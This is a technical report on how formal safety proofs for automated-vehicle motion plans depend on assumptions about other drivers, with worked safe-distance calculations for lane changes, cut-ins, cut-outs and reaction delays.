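# Robustness of verified motion plans to moving obstacles such as a lead vehicle that changes lanes

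## What is a verified motion plan, and what does it assume about other vehicles?

A motion plan for an automated vehicle specifies its position, heading and speed at each moment over the next few seconds. A verified motion plan comes with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the planned motion meets a stated safety condition, usually that the vehicle hits nothing. Verified motion planning combines motion planning, which comes from robotics, with formal methods, a branch of computer science that developed around proving digital circuits and computer programs correct. Unlike a circuit, an automated vehicle has to deal with other drivers, so whoever writes the proof must decide in advance what those drivers may do.

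In this report, the ego vehicle is the automated vehicle under discussion, and the lead vehicle is the nearest vehicle ahead of it in the same lane.

### Layers and cycles

A route planner picks the roads, like a navigation system, and doesn't need to know about the surrounding traffic. In *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025), a behaviour planner then chooses a manoeuvre, such as following, changing lanes or yielding, and a trajectory planner turns it into positions and times. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) calls the same stages path, behaviour and motion planning. A tracking controller then computes the steering and acceleration that keep the vehicle on the planned trajectory.

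In the usual formulation, which Hu and colleagues set out, a trajectory planner looks for the control inputs that minimise a quantity such as discomfort or lost time, subject to three kinds of constraint. The motion must obey the vehicle's dynamics, it must respect limits on quantities such as speed and steering, and at every time step the vehicle's state must lie in the free space, which is the set of states in which the vehicle touches nothing. When other vehicles are moving, the free space changes over time, and the planner needs to know it for future time steps. A trajectory planner therefore generally takes a prediction of the other road users' motion as an input, and any error in the prediction becomes an error in the free-space constraint.

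All this runs in a loop. In Autoware, an open-source driving system examined in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026), the perception software builds a model of the surroundings from sensor data, the planning software computes a trajectory, and the control software converts it into commands. The vehicle's new position and speed then feed back into perception. The controller also runs a faster inner loop, comparing the vehicle's state with the trajectory and correcting any deviation every 0.03 seconds by default. The planner and the controller can run at different rates. The architecture in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) has a separate block that resamples the planned trajectory at the controller's rate.

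The outer loop has a planning horizon, which is how far into the future the planner computes and checks a plan, and a decision period, which is the time between one planning decision and the next. If the horizon is six seconds and the decision period is 0.2 seconds, for example, the vehicle drives only the first 0.2 seconds of each plan before a newer one replaces it. The other 5.8 seconds still matter because a plan can be free of collisions up to its horizon and yet end at full speed just short of a wall, and the next round of planning may find no way out. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a system that checks driving decisions proposed by a large language model, therefore keeps in reserve a fail-safe trajectory, a fallback motion that brings the vehicle to a safe state.

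### Proof and testing

With enough test drives or simulations, engineers can find many faults, but they cannot show that none remain. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) compare testing with proof in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*. A test runs one version of the control software with particular settings, for instance a top speed of 2 m/s. A single proof can leave the top speed as a symbol V and cover every speed from zero to V, for every value of V. However, the proof covers only the situations in its model of the vehicle and the road, and it cannot establish that the model is realistic. Engineers therefore still need to test the real vehicle, even though they can test it only in some situations.

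Most verification of motion plans uses one of three techniques. In one of these, theorem proving, a person writes the model and the safety condition as logical formulas, then builds a proof with the help of a program that checks each step. Mitsch and colleagues used a prover called KeYmaera, whose logic describes both discrete decisions, such as braking, and the continuous motion that follows. Theorem proving can handle an unlimited number of other vehicles, but it is slow and takes skill. According to *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, most provers are not automatic enough to run on a moving vehicle.

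The result holds for the model, which must still be compared with the software. Ishii proved that an abstract version of Autoware's controller brings the vehicle within a chosen tolerance of its target, then recorded the actual controller's signals in simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku, Tokyo, and checked whether they met the conditions of the proof. The implementation reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 metres in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. A proof that a planned line is clear of obstacles should therefore include a margin around the line at least as large as the position error.

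Model checking replaces the hand-built proof with a search. The engineer describes the system as states and transitions, and a program checks every possible execution. If it finds a violation, it returns the execution in which the violation occurs. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) applied this method to software that lets vehicles drive in a close convoy. One of the verified properties was that if a vehicle never registers that it has changed lane, it never switches to the automatic speed controller. Checking the individual vehicle's decision software took around 12 hours. The number of states grows very quickly as the model becomes more detailed, so users of the method simplify. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019), in *From Specifications to Behavior*, reduced continuous traffic to a sequence of abstract situations and checked planned manoeuvres against traffic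 rules in that form. Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, describe an earlier overtaking system in which the check took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling the model and passing messages took about three seconds. To avoid this delay, they built a small model checker into the robot's code. It plans from a snapshot of the surroundings and assumes that everything in the snapshot is stationary.

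Reachability analysis starts from all the states the vehicle might now be in, given sensor error, and computes every state it could reach at each time step up to the horizon. If none of these sets touches an unsafe region, no execution of the model can either. Exact sets generally can't be computed, so the program computes slightly larger ones, which may lead it to reject a safe plan but not to accept a dangerous one. Lin and colleagues instead compute the states that the ego vehicle could reach while avoiding other road users. If that set becomes empty before the horizon, no acceptable motion exists. Enlarging this set, however, can make it non-empty even when it contains no drivable motion, so a planner still has to find a trajectory inside it.

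These techniques are used either before deployment (offline) or while driving (online). An offline check covers a controller in every situation the model includes, and it can take as long as 12 hours. An online check covers one plan, given the current positions of the vehicles present, and must finish within the decision period. Offline proofs work well for following a vehicle along a lane, because the situation has few variables. General traffic has too many, and an offline analysis may miss the situation that occurs. For this reason, most of the methods for arbitrary mixed traffic in the survey by Mehdipour and colleagues run online, and reachability analysis is the most popular. Runtime monitoring is a lighter method that checks only the current execution against a formal requirement, rather than all possible executions.

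### The conditional form of a guarantee

Whatever the technique, the result is a conditional statement. In the logic that Mitsch and colleagues use it has the form

F → [α]G

which reads: if F is true at the start, then G is true after every run of α. For a vehicle, F might state that it begins with enough room to stop. G states that it has not collided. Everything else is in α: the control software, the physics of braking, and the behaviour open to other road users. The delay of the control loop belongs there as well, as an upper bound on the time between one decision and the next. Without such a bound no proof could succeed, since the model would include runs in which the controller never acts.

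If the model's assumptions hold, no collision occurs. If a driver does something that α leaves out, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Some of the conditions concern the ego vehicle, such as the accuracy of its sensors and the grip of its tyres. Its makers can measure these or build in a margin, but they have no such control over the conditions that concern other road users.

### Three assumptions about everyone else

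The strongest assumption is that other vehicles stand still, or keep their present speed and lane. Mitsch and colleagues prove "static safety" on the condition that obstacles never move, which is reasonable for walls and parked cars. For moving traffic, the corresponding assumption is constant speed. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² is 16 centimetres behind its constant-speed prediction after a fifth of a second and 36 metres behind after three seconds. Mehdipour and colleagues note that methods which assume the vehicle in front moves at constant velocity do not necessarily prove safety in mixed traffic, where people drive some of the vehicles.

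A most-likely prediction is better informed. A model, often trained on recorded traffic, computes a single expected trajectory for each road user, which may include a turn or a lane change. This is a large improvement in the average case, but the proof still covers only one future, so it does not hold if a driver does even the second most likely thing. Lin and colleagues, who test their system with most-likely predictions among others, say that the degree of guarantee depends on how accurate the predictions are.

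The weakest assumption is that each road user may do anything within stated limits, for example on acceleration. Set-based prediction computes the region that another road user could occupy at each future time under those limits, and the ego vehicle's plan has to stay clear of all of it. This makes the guarantee stronger because it covers more possible behavior, but it leaves the ego vehicle less room on the road.

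Someone still has to choose the limits that a plan assumes on other vehicles' behaviour. IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering body IEEE published in April 2022, sets out the minimum that designers should assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a number of common scenarios. These assumptions concern properties of motion, which IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) calls kinematic properties. The standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group on behavioural safety states that it does not guarantee the safety of the overall system.

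### The safe distance

The best-known guarantee of this kind concerns the gap to the vehicle in front. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep a "sufficient distance" to avoid a collision if that vehicle suddenly slows or stops, but doesn't specify the distance. Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, notes that an earlier verification project assumed five metres, and instead derives the distance and checks the derivation with a theorem prover.

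Let the ego vehicle travel at speed v and brake with deceleration b, and let the lead vehicle travel at v_lead and brake with deceleration b_lead. The lead vehicle now brakes as hard as it can. Its speed falls steadily to zero, and it covers v_lead²/(2b_lead) before it stops. The ego vehicle does not respond at once. Its reaction delay t is the time from a change in traffic to the vehicle's physical response: sensing the change, waiting for the next decision, computing, and building up pressure in the brakes. During the delay it covers v·t at unchanged speed, and afterwards v²/(2b) under braking. It comes to rest behind the lead vehicle if the gap at the start was larger than

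d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead) + v·t

If both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and brake at 8 m/s², with a delay of half a second, the braking terms cancel and the safe distance is 15 metres. If the lead vehicle travels at 20 m/s instead, the safe distance rises to about 46 metres.

The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop, so it could miss a collision on the way. This cannot happen if the lead vehicle brakes at least as hard as the ego vehicle can, because once the gap begins to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the ego vehicle stops, so checking the final gap is enough. If the lead vehicle brakes less hard, the formula can fail. For example, if the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², the lead vehicle travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and there is no delay, the formula gives a minimum gap of 6.25 metres. After 2.5 seconds, both vehicles have slowed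 to 10 m/s and the ego vehicle has gained 12.5 metres on the lead vehicle, so even a starting gap of 10 metres, which satisfies the formula, would end in a collision. Rizaldi's checker uses a separate expression that gives a larger gap in such cases. A designer can also avoid them by assuming that the lead vehicle's brakes are at least as good as the ego vehicle's, and accepting the longer gap that results.

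The safe distance is a simple example of the third assumption. The lead vehicle may accelerate, hold its speed, or brake no harder than b_lead. Calculating the distance for braking at b_lead covers all these cases, because the lead vehicle is further ahead at every moment if it brakes less hard or doesn't brake.

That simplicity depends on everything happening in one lane. The formula covers the lead vehicle but not a car in the next lane or whatever is in the road beyond the lead vehicle, and either could become the next lead vehicle. In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the ego vehicle's lane ahead of it and becomes the new lead vehicle, at a gap that its driver chose. In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the lane and the next thing ahead takes its place, possibly something that the departing vehicle had been hiding. Regulation No. 157 from UNECE, the United Nations commission that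 writes vehicle regulations, lists both as critical scenarios for automated lane keeping, along with sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. Its description of a cut-out includes a third vehicle, the one in front of the lead vehicle, with its own speed and distance. Cars also wander within their lanes, so guidance in the regulation counts a lane change as perceptible only once the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.

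## Why can a plan proved safe for a fixed scene fail when the lead vehicle changes lanes?

Suppose the model α in a guarantee F → [α]G lets the lead vehicle brake at up to 6 m/s² but keeps it in its lane. If the driver then moves left, the proof is still valid but no longer applies, because α doesn't include that move. Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues state the same limit for a motion planner they built in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. They proved that its plans meet their logical specification and that rounding errors cannot make it wrong, so its correctness depends only on whether its models of the ego vehicle and the surroundings are valid.

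Most lane changes do not lead to a collision. But if one invalidates the safety proof, then until the ego vehicle has a new plan, it is carrying out a motion that nobody has shown to be safe in the new situation. The proof's assumption about other vehicles can become false in four ways. The planner may have treated a moving vehicle as fixed, predicted the wrong motion for it, or kept its distance from a vehicle that is no longer the lead vehicle. There may also be an object in the road that the sensors could not detect. These problems need different remedies. Planning more often helps if the planner treated a moving vehicle as fixed, but it does not make a hidden car visible.

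### A frozen position

The simplest planners consider only where other vehicles are at the moment of planning. *An Autonomous Vehicle Control Stack* (Rodionova, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2017) presents a complete set of planning and control software as a benchmark for verification tools. Its trajectory planner approximates one that ran on a Toyota Prius. Every T milliseconds, the software marks the current positions of the other vehicles on a cost map, which penalizes space near obstacles, and picks the lowest-penalty smooth curve towards the next waypoint. The map leaves out speed, so until the next update the planner treats a parked car and one travelling at 25 m/s the same way.

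This error is harmless behind a lead vehicle that keeps going, because the ego vehicle only avoids a place that the lead vehicle has already left. It can cause a collision when the plan goes around the obstacle. Suppose the ego vehicle travels at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car travelling at 10 m/s. It plans to move into the left lane, pass the place where the car was, and be back in the right lane 50 metres from where it started. That clears the other car by 20 metres on the map, but both vehicles actually reach the 50-metre mark after two seconds.

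If T is short, a new plan will usually correct the error in time. However, the benchmark's assumption that planning takes no time is optimistic. A real vehicle keeps moving during the computation, so it should plan from where it will be when the computation ends. Rodionova and colleagues list this omission among their limitations. At 25 m/s, a vehicle travels 75 metres during a three-second delay, as in the overtaking system that Chandler and colleagues describe.

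### A wrong prediction

A planner can instead assign the other vehicle a future motion, or a range of motions, but the driver may do something else. This can happen even when the verification is exhaustive, as in *APEX* (O'Kelly, Abbas and colleagues, 2016), one of the better-known attempts to verify lane changes. APEX checks a behaviour planner and a trajectory planner together. Earlier work typically divided the possible states into a grid of fixed-size cells and then checked the two planners separately. That approach needs a buffer around each obstacle, which rules out many drivable plans, and its simplified controllers need several rounds of refinement before they can run on a car. APEX instead traces each decision of the behaviour planner through to the resulting smooth trajectory and the vehicle's motion along it.

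O'Kelly (2021), in *Accelerated Risk Assessment And Domain Adaptation For Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis with a chapter adapted from this work, describes a lane change. The ego vehicle drives at about 11 m/s behind a slower car in the right lane of a two-lane, one-way road. As it approaches the slower car, the behaviour planner switches from following the lane to changing lanes. The trajectory planner computes a set of smooth curves towards a point in the left lane and selects one, and a controller steers along it. The program dReach then searches for any run of this model that starts from a permitted state and ends in a collision.

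With a buffer of 15 metres between the cars, dReach took 31 seconds to find a collision. In it, the car ahead stops, and the ego vehicle, which starts at a slight angle and away from its planned line, clips the other car's left rear bumper. O'Kelly then raised the buffer to 20 metres, so that the lane change began earlier, and assumed a more accurate estimate of the ego vehicle's state, cutting the uncertainty in its sideways position from 10 centimetres to 5. After 374 seconds, dReach returned "safe", meaning that no run of the revised model ends in a collision. Sampling could not have established this. Trying just ten values for each of the seven variables that describe each car would take 10¹⁴ simulations, which O'Kelly puts at 30 million years of computing in real time.

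In both versions, the car ahead could have any speed from 0 to 11.1 m/s, and this wide range exposed the fault in the first design. But O'Kelly describes no lane change by that car, and the parameters listed for the case do not include a decision period. dReach proved that the ego vehicle can safely pull out around a car that may be slow or stationary, provided that the car stays in its lane.

Now let the slower car pull out too. Take an ego vehicle at 11 m/s and a car ahead at 4 m/s, both within the ranges that dReach covered, and assume that each can brake at 6 m/s² and that the ego vehicle's reaction delay is one second. The safe distance is then 19.75 metres, so a buffer of 20 metres is just enough. The ego vehicle begins its lane change and closes at 7 m/s. The gap soon drops below the safe distance, as it does in any overtaking manoeuvre, and this is acceptable only because the two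 cars will be in different lanes. After 1.7 seconds, the gap is 8 metres, and at that moment the slower car moves into the left lane as well. To avoid it by braking, the ego vehicle needs

7 × 1 + 7²/(2 × 6) = 7 + 4.1 = 11.1 metres

The first term is how much the gap shrinks during the reaction delay, and the second is how much it shrinks while the ego vehicle brakes to the other car's speed. With a gap of only 8 metres, the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6 m/s. The slower driver did not brake or do anything else unusual, and may only have wanted to overtake someone too.

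An obvious response is to give the other car more freedom in the model. O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam (2017) did this in *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* for an ego vehicle turning right at a T-junction onto a road with an approaching car. The approaching car could change its acceleration arbitrarily, within bounds, at every moment. The analysis soon produced a collision in which that car sped up and hit the ego vehicle from behind. O'Kelly and colleagues considered this unreasonable, since the driver behind is liable for such a crash, and added a condition that ends the scenario before it can happen. The next collision revealed a real design fault, because the ego vehicle failed to yield to an accelerating car. They made the ego vehicle wait for a larger gap and used dReach to prove the corrected design safe, but only for approaching drivers who do not ram the car in front.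 The model has to give the other car enough freedom to cover what drivers do, but not so much that no controller can pass.

Computing time also keeps these models small. According to O'Kelly, the time needed for the analysis can grow exponentially with the number of modes in the behaviour planner. Adding vehicles to the T-junction, or widening the range of starting states, made every run time out, and one analysis ran for more than a month without progress. The 2016 paper had presented APEX's ability to work without simplified vehicle controllers as an advantage. A year later, O'Kelly and colleagues replaced the trajectory planner's optimisation with a neural network trained to reproduce its results, because dReach could not handle the original. By 2021, O'Kelly considered simplified models of perception, trajectory generation and localisation necessary for any practical verification. The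 goal in the PRECISE Center's project description, *Autonomous Vehicle Plan Verification and Execution*, was to verify safe decisions in all possible interactions with vehicles, pedestrians and others, but the lane-change proof covers only one interaction with one car.

For a highway with two other vehicles, the 2017 work relied on testing. The ego vehicle could change lanes if the other lane had enough room, and over 10,000 simulated runs it stayed at least 5.5 metres from the other cars. This model did include a time step to represent the sampling rate. After switching to a speed or distance controller, the ego vehicle had to stay in that mode for at least 0.05 seconds. At a closing speed of 7 m/s, the gap shrinks by 35 centimetres in that time, compared with 7 metres during the one-second delay in the overtaking example, so including a short sampling interval in a model does not account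 for the whole reaction delay.

Formal methods can account for lane changes by other drivers. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* applies model checking to a behaviour planner, using a model of a road with three straight lanes in which each other car is either in one lane or partway through a change between two. A proof in such a model can cover a slower car that pulls out at the wrong moment, if the model's rules allow it to.

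### A different lead vehicle

Even if every prediction is right, a plan can fail by keeping a safe distance from the wrong vehicle. Safe distance and time to collision are defined relative to the vehicle in front, and when the ego vehicle is about to choose a lane, more than one vehicle may count as the one in front.

*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that takes this into account. It starts from a single scene and creates a separate branch for each action open to the ego vehicle. In each branch, it identifies the vehicle in front again before applying the safety rule, which requires a time to collision of more than two seconds. In the paper's example, the ego vehicle travels at 5 m/s towards the end of a lane that splits in two. Each of the two new lanes has one car in it, 5.5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, measured between bumpers. The car in the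 left lane travels at 5 m/s and the car in the right lane at 2 m/s.

If the ego vehicle goes left, the gap stays the same and the plan passes. If it goes right, the gap closes at 3 m/s and is gone after 1.8 seconds, so the plan fails. Which vehicle counts as the lead, and whether it is far enough away, therefore depends on the ego vehicle's lane. In a variation, the ego vehicle first slows to 2 m/s and no longer reaches the split within two seconds, so no vehicle counts as being in front and MakSafe reports no violation.

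However, only the ego vehicle's choices create branches, and every other car is assumed to keep a constant acceleration. If the driver on the left slowed to 2 m/s, the left branch would become as bad as the right one. Labzhaniia and colleagues state that the verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast. This assumption keeps the check fast. If the ego vehicle and ten other drivers each had two options, a single round of choices would produce 2,048 combinations instead of two. Without those combinations, one check takes 23 to 61 microseconds with 10 to 50 vehicles nearby, so a planner could easily repeat it at every decision.

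Repeating the check matters because other drivers can also change which vehicle is in front. Proofs about following a vehicle usually show that if there is enough room at the start of a decision period, the controller's choice leaves enough room at the end of it, and so on for the whole drive. Suppose the ego vehicle is 45 metres behind a lead vehicle. Both travel at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s², and the reaction delay is 1.5 seconds, so the safe distance is 37.5 metres. If another car cuts in 20 metres ahead, the proof no longer applies, because the controller did not choose the new gap. F becomes false and stays false until the ego vehicle has dropped back. The vehicles do not collide if the new lead vehicle holds its speed, but if it immediately brakes at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it three seconds later at a closing speed of 9 m/s.

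### A hidden object

In a cut-out, the lead vehicle leaves the ego vehicle's lane. This example uses the same speeds, brakes and delay as the last one, with the original gap of 45 metres and no vehicle cutting in. When the lead vehicle changes lanes, it reveals a stopped car 75 metres ahead of the ego vehicle.

During the reaction delay, the ego vehicle covers 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 metres, which leaves 37.5 metres for braking. It needs 25²/(2 × 6) = 52.1 metres. Stopping therefore takes 89.6 metres in all, 14.6 more than there are, and the speed at impact is

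√(25² − 2 × 6 × 37.5) = √175 ≈ 13 m/s

or about 48 km/h. A Tesla driving on Autopilot in Culver City, California, met the same arrangement in 2018, when the vehicle ahead changed lanes and a parked fire engine stood in the road.

The ego vehicle kept the safe distance throughout, and the lead vehicle never braked harder than the proof assumed. The proof did not apply because it also assumed that the road beyond the lead vehicle was clear. The safe-distance formula includes the lead vehicle's own stopping distance, here 52.1 metres, in the room available to the ego vehicle, but the stopped car was standing in that space. If the lead vehicle had braked on an empty road, it would have come to rest 97.1 metres from the ego vehicle's starting position, leaving 7.5 metres to spare.

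This differs from a change of lead vehicle because the planner has to leave room for something it has not detected. If both cars ahead had been visible, the planner could have checked its distance to each and slowed down earlier. Allowing for larger sensor errors would not have helped. In O'Kelly's lane-change model, for instance, uncertainty is represented as a range of starting states for the cars in the scene, and widening that range does not add another car.

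When a sudden cut-out reveals an obstacle, the obstacle may be the reason for the cut-out. Here, the lead vehicle had less than 30 metres left and needed 52 to stop, so its driver could avoid a crash only by steering. If the driver had braked instead, the lead vehicle would have hit the stopped car and decelerated much faster than 6 m/s², so the assumption about its braking would also have been false.

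## How much distance does a moving obstacle require, and how much does a shorter decision period save?

When another vehicle does something that a proof doesn't cover, the ego vehicle needs enough room to stop, which it can get by keeping a longer gap or reacting sooner. In the cut-out example, a reaction delay of 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5 would have cut the stopping distance from 89.6 to 64.6 metres, and the ego vehicle would have stopped about ten metres short of the stopped car. Mitsch and colleagues proved two conditions that link the gap to the delay, one for stationary obstacles and one for obstacles that may move. A designer can use these conditions to calculate how much distance a faster planner saves and how much the vehicle needs no matter how fast the planner is.

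### A stationary obstacle

The ego vehicle travels at speed v, can brake at b and can accelerate at up to A. Up to ε seconds may pass before its next decision takes effect. Mitsch and colleagues define ε as a bound for the whole control loop, so it corresponds to the reaction delay and equals the decision period only if the rest of the loop takes no time. The calculations below assume this at first and drop the assumption later.

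At each decision, the controller may brake fully, stay where it is if it has already stopped, or choose a new curve and accelerate along it. It may brake at any time, but it must check the distance before it accelerates, because the vehicle may then speed up for the full ε seconds. During that time it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Braking from the higher speed takes (v + Aε)²/(2b), which can be written as

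v²/(2b) + (A/b)(Aε²/2 + εv)

Adding the distance covered during the delay gives the condition for a stationary obstacle:

distance > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The term v²/(2b) is the braking distance from the current speed. The last bracket is the distance the vehicle covers during the delay. This distance is multiplied by 1 + A/b, where the 1 accounts for the distance itself and A/b for the extra braking distance needed to lose the speed gained during the delay. If the vehicle does not accelerate, A is zero and only v²/(2b) + εv remains, which is the ego vehicle's part of the safe-distance formula.

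Like the proofs about following a vehicle, this one works by induction over decisions. Its invariant, which no decision can make false, is that the distance to every obstacle exceeds the vehicle's stopping distance, v²/(2b). Suppose the vehicle drives at 20 m/s just over 61.3 metres from a wall, with b = 6 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and ε = 1 s. In one second of full acceleration it covers 21 metres and reaches 22 m/s. It then has just over 40.3 metres left and needs 40.3 metres to stop. The invariant still holds, so the vehicle can at least brake along its present curve if it finds no other safe one.

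Two simplifications make the proof manageable. First, Mitsch and colleagues show that a steering vehicle stays within a square centered on its starting point whose half-width is the distance driven, so they don't need to calculate its exact position on a curve. This makes the condition stricter than necessary in diagonal directions, by a factor of at most √2. Second, they cover any number of obstacles by modeling one arbitrary obstacle at each decision. The result holds for every possible choice, including the nearest obstacle.

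### An obstacle that may move

Now suppose that the obstacle can move at any speed up to V in any direction. The speed limit is the only assumption about its motion. It may reverse direction in an instant, and in one version of the proof it may do so any number of times between two decisions of the ego vehicle. The worst case is an obstacle that heads straight for the ego vehicle at speed V until the ego vehicle has stopped. Stopping takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds, which is the delay plus the braking time from the higher speed. In that time the obstacle covers

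V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) = Vv/b + (A/b + 1)εV

Adding this to the stationary condition gives

distance > v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

The term Vv/b is the distance the obstacle travels while the ego vehicle brakes from its current speed. The V in the last bracket accounts for the obstacle's motion during the delay and, if the ego vehicle has accelerated, during the extra braking time.

This condition guarantees passive safety, which means that the ego vehicle is never moving when a collision occurs. A proof cannot rule out every collision with such an unrestricted obstacle, because the obstacle may drive into the stopped ego vehicle. But if all road users were passively safe, no collisions would happen, because at least one of the two parties to a collision must be moving.

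Mitsch and colleagues calculated how much moving obstacles reduce the permitted speed of a small indoor robot that accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s² and has a decision period ε of 0.05 seconds. When the nearest obstacle is 1.25 metres away, the robot may drive at 1.48 m/s if obstacles stand still, but only at 0.77 m/s if they may move at up to 1 m/s. In a doorway, with obstacles 25 centimetres away, the permitted speed falls from 0.61 to 0.12 m/s. A second robot, which accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², may not drive through the doorway at all with an ε of 0.1 seconds and obstacles that move at up to 2 m/s.

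A passively safe vehicle can still stop where others cannot avoid it, for instance across an oncoming lane. Passive friendly safety therefore also requires the ego vehicle to leave the obstacle enough room to stop. If the obstacle takes up to τ seconds to react and can brake at b_o or harder, this adds

V²/(2b_o) + τV

to the required distance. The proof is harder, because it has to establish that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time. In the logic of Mitsch and colleagues, this takes the form F → ⟨α⟩G, meaning that if F is true at the start, at least one run of α leads to G. With the obstacle from the passive safety proof, this would be trivial, since an obstacle that can take on any velocity in an instant can also stop in an instant. For this part they therefore used an obstacle whose speed changes only through acceleration and braking.

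Passive safety would also require the ego vehicle to stop for a car that follows it closely, because that car violates the distance condition. Passive orientation safety limits the ego vehicle's responsibility to obstacles within its field of view. The vehicle must keep the required distance from those obstacles and be able to stop before it leaves the area that it could see when it chose its curve. If an obstacle from outside this area hits the vehicle, the obstacle is responsible.

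Mitsch and colleagues consider this notion suitable for structured spaces such as roads with lanes, but they note that two vehicles driving side by side may collide if their paths cross and both can only see a narrow area ahead. Lane markings prevent this as long as both vehicles stay in their lanes, but a lane change removes that protection unless both can see far enough to the side. Their model describes the field of view only by its angle, so it does not represent a stopped car hidden behind the lead vehicle. The ego vehicle must be able to stop before it drives out of that angle. This eventually happens on a curve but never on a straight road, where the requirement is therefore always met.

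### What a shorter delay saves

The table gives the required distance for different delays when both speeds, v and V, are 20 m/s (72 km/h), with b = 6 m/s² and A = 2 m/s² as before. The last column is for a lead vehicle that travels in the same direction at 20 m/s and brakes at no more than 6 m/s². This distance is the one for a stationary obstacle minus the 33.3 metres the lead vehicle covers while braking.

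| Delay ε | Stationary obstacle | Obstacle moving at up to 20 m/s in any direction | Lead vehicle at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 61.3 m | 154.7 m | 28.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 47.0 m | 127.0 m | 13.7 m |
| 0.1 s | 36.0 m | 105.3 m | 2.7 m |
| 0 s (limit) | 33.3 m | 100.0 m | 0 m |

Cutting the decision period ε from 1 second to 0.1 seconds reduces the required distance by 25.3 metres for a stationary obstacle and 49.3 metres for a moving one. At these speeds, each tenth of a second adds roughly 2.7 metres if the obstacle is stationary and 5.4 metres if it is moving.

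Shortening the decision period does not reduce v²/(2b) or Vv/b, which come to 33.3 and 66.7 metres here, because these terms depend on the speeds and the brakes. With ε at 0.1 seconds, eliminating the remaining delay would save another 5.3 metres in the moving case, whereas slowing the ego vehicle from 20 to 15 m/s would save 31.9. Poor grip has a similarly large effect. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version of the condition for brakes that deliver only part of their intended force. At 80 percent of that force, the distance rises from 105.3 to 130.7 metres, which cancels about half of what the shorter delay had saved. Passive friendly safety adds 53.3 metres at any ε, assuming that the other vehicle also brakes at 6 m/s² and reacts within a second.

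For traffic moving the same way, the moving-obstacle condition is far too cautious. It assumes that a car travelling ahead at 72 km/h could suddenly be driving towards the ego vehicle at the same speed. The 105.3-metre gap it requires puts the ego vehicle more than five seconds behind, and in busy traffic other drivers would soon move into the space. The condition also applies in every direction, so a car 3.5 metres away in the next lane would violate it and force the ego vehicle to brake to a standstill. The condition makes more sense for a robot among pedestrians, or for a road where an oncoming car might enter the ego vehicle's lane.

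A shorter delay has the greatest relative benefit behind a lead vehicle, because the two braking distances cancel and almost all of the remaining gap comes from the delay. Shortening the delay to 0.1 seconds removes 90 percent of that gap. The assumption about the lead vehicle's brakes then matters more than how fast the planner runs. If the lead vehicle can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6, it stops in 25 metres and the required gap rises from 2.7 to 11 metres.

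These figures assume that planning more often can shorten the whole delay. Suppose instead that sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take a fixed 0.4 seconds, the reaction time that Lin and colleagues assign to the ego vehicle in their safe-distance rule. Traffic may change just after the planner takes its snapshot, so the worst-case delay ε is the decision period plus 0.4 seconds. Reducing the period from 1 second to 0.1 lowers ε from 1.4 seconds to 0.5, and the distance required for a moving obstacle falls from 177.3 to 127.0 metres. Halving the period to 0.05 seconds saves only another 2.7 metres. The fixed 0.4 seconds account for over 21 metres, which the designer can reduce only with faster sensors, computers or brakes.

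The basic condition also leaves room for full acceleration during the delay, even if the ego vehicle is going to hold its speed. Mitsch and colleagues proved a refined version that uses the vehicle's planned acceleration instead. At constant speed, this lowers the distance required for a moving obstacle from 154.7 to 140.0 metres when the delay is one second. When the delay is 0.1 seconds, it lowers the distance only from 105.3 to 104.0 metres, because the vehicle has little time to gain speed.

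### Computing time

A vehicle can decide every 0.1 seconds only if it can finish its computations in that time. In Lin and colleagues' system, checking the language model's proposals took 0.033 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.018. Decisions took 0.67 seconds with a small version of Qwen3 running locally and 5.56 seconds with GPT-4o running in the cloud. At 20 m/s, the ego vehicle covers less than a metre during the check, 13 metres during a decision with Qwen3 and 111 metres with GPT-4o. Checking all 12 combinations of speed and lane actions, without any language model, took longer than checking the three that a model had proposed, but less time than the model took to propose them.

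A slow language model need not lengthen the reaction delay, because the system uses a fail-safe trajectory when the model's answer is late. The delay therefore depends on the check and the fallback. However, the vehicle may make poor progress if it has to brake each time an answer is late.

The driving simulations did not test whether GPT-4o could make decisions in time. It chose an action for every 0.2 seconds of simulated time, and each run lasted up to 30 steps, or six seconds. At 5.56 seconds per decision, a full run takes nearly three minutes to compute. In real time, the model would have answered only once before the run ended. Lin and colleagues do not state whether the simulator waited for the model, but these timings imply that it did. The runs with set-based prediction had no collisions, which is evidence that the checked decisions were good, but not that they could have arrived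 in time.

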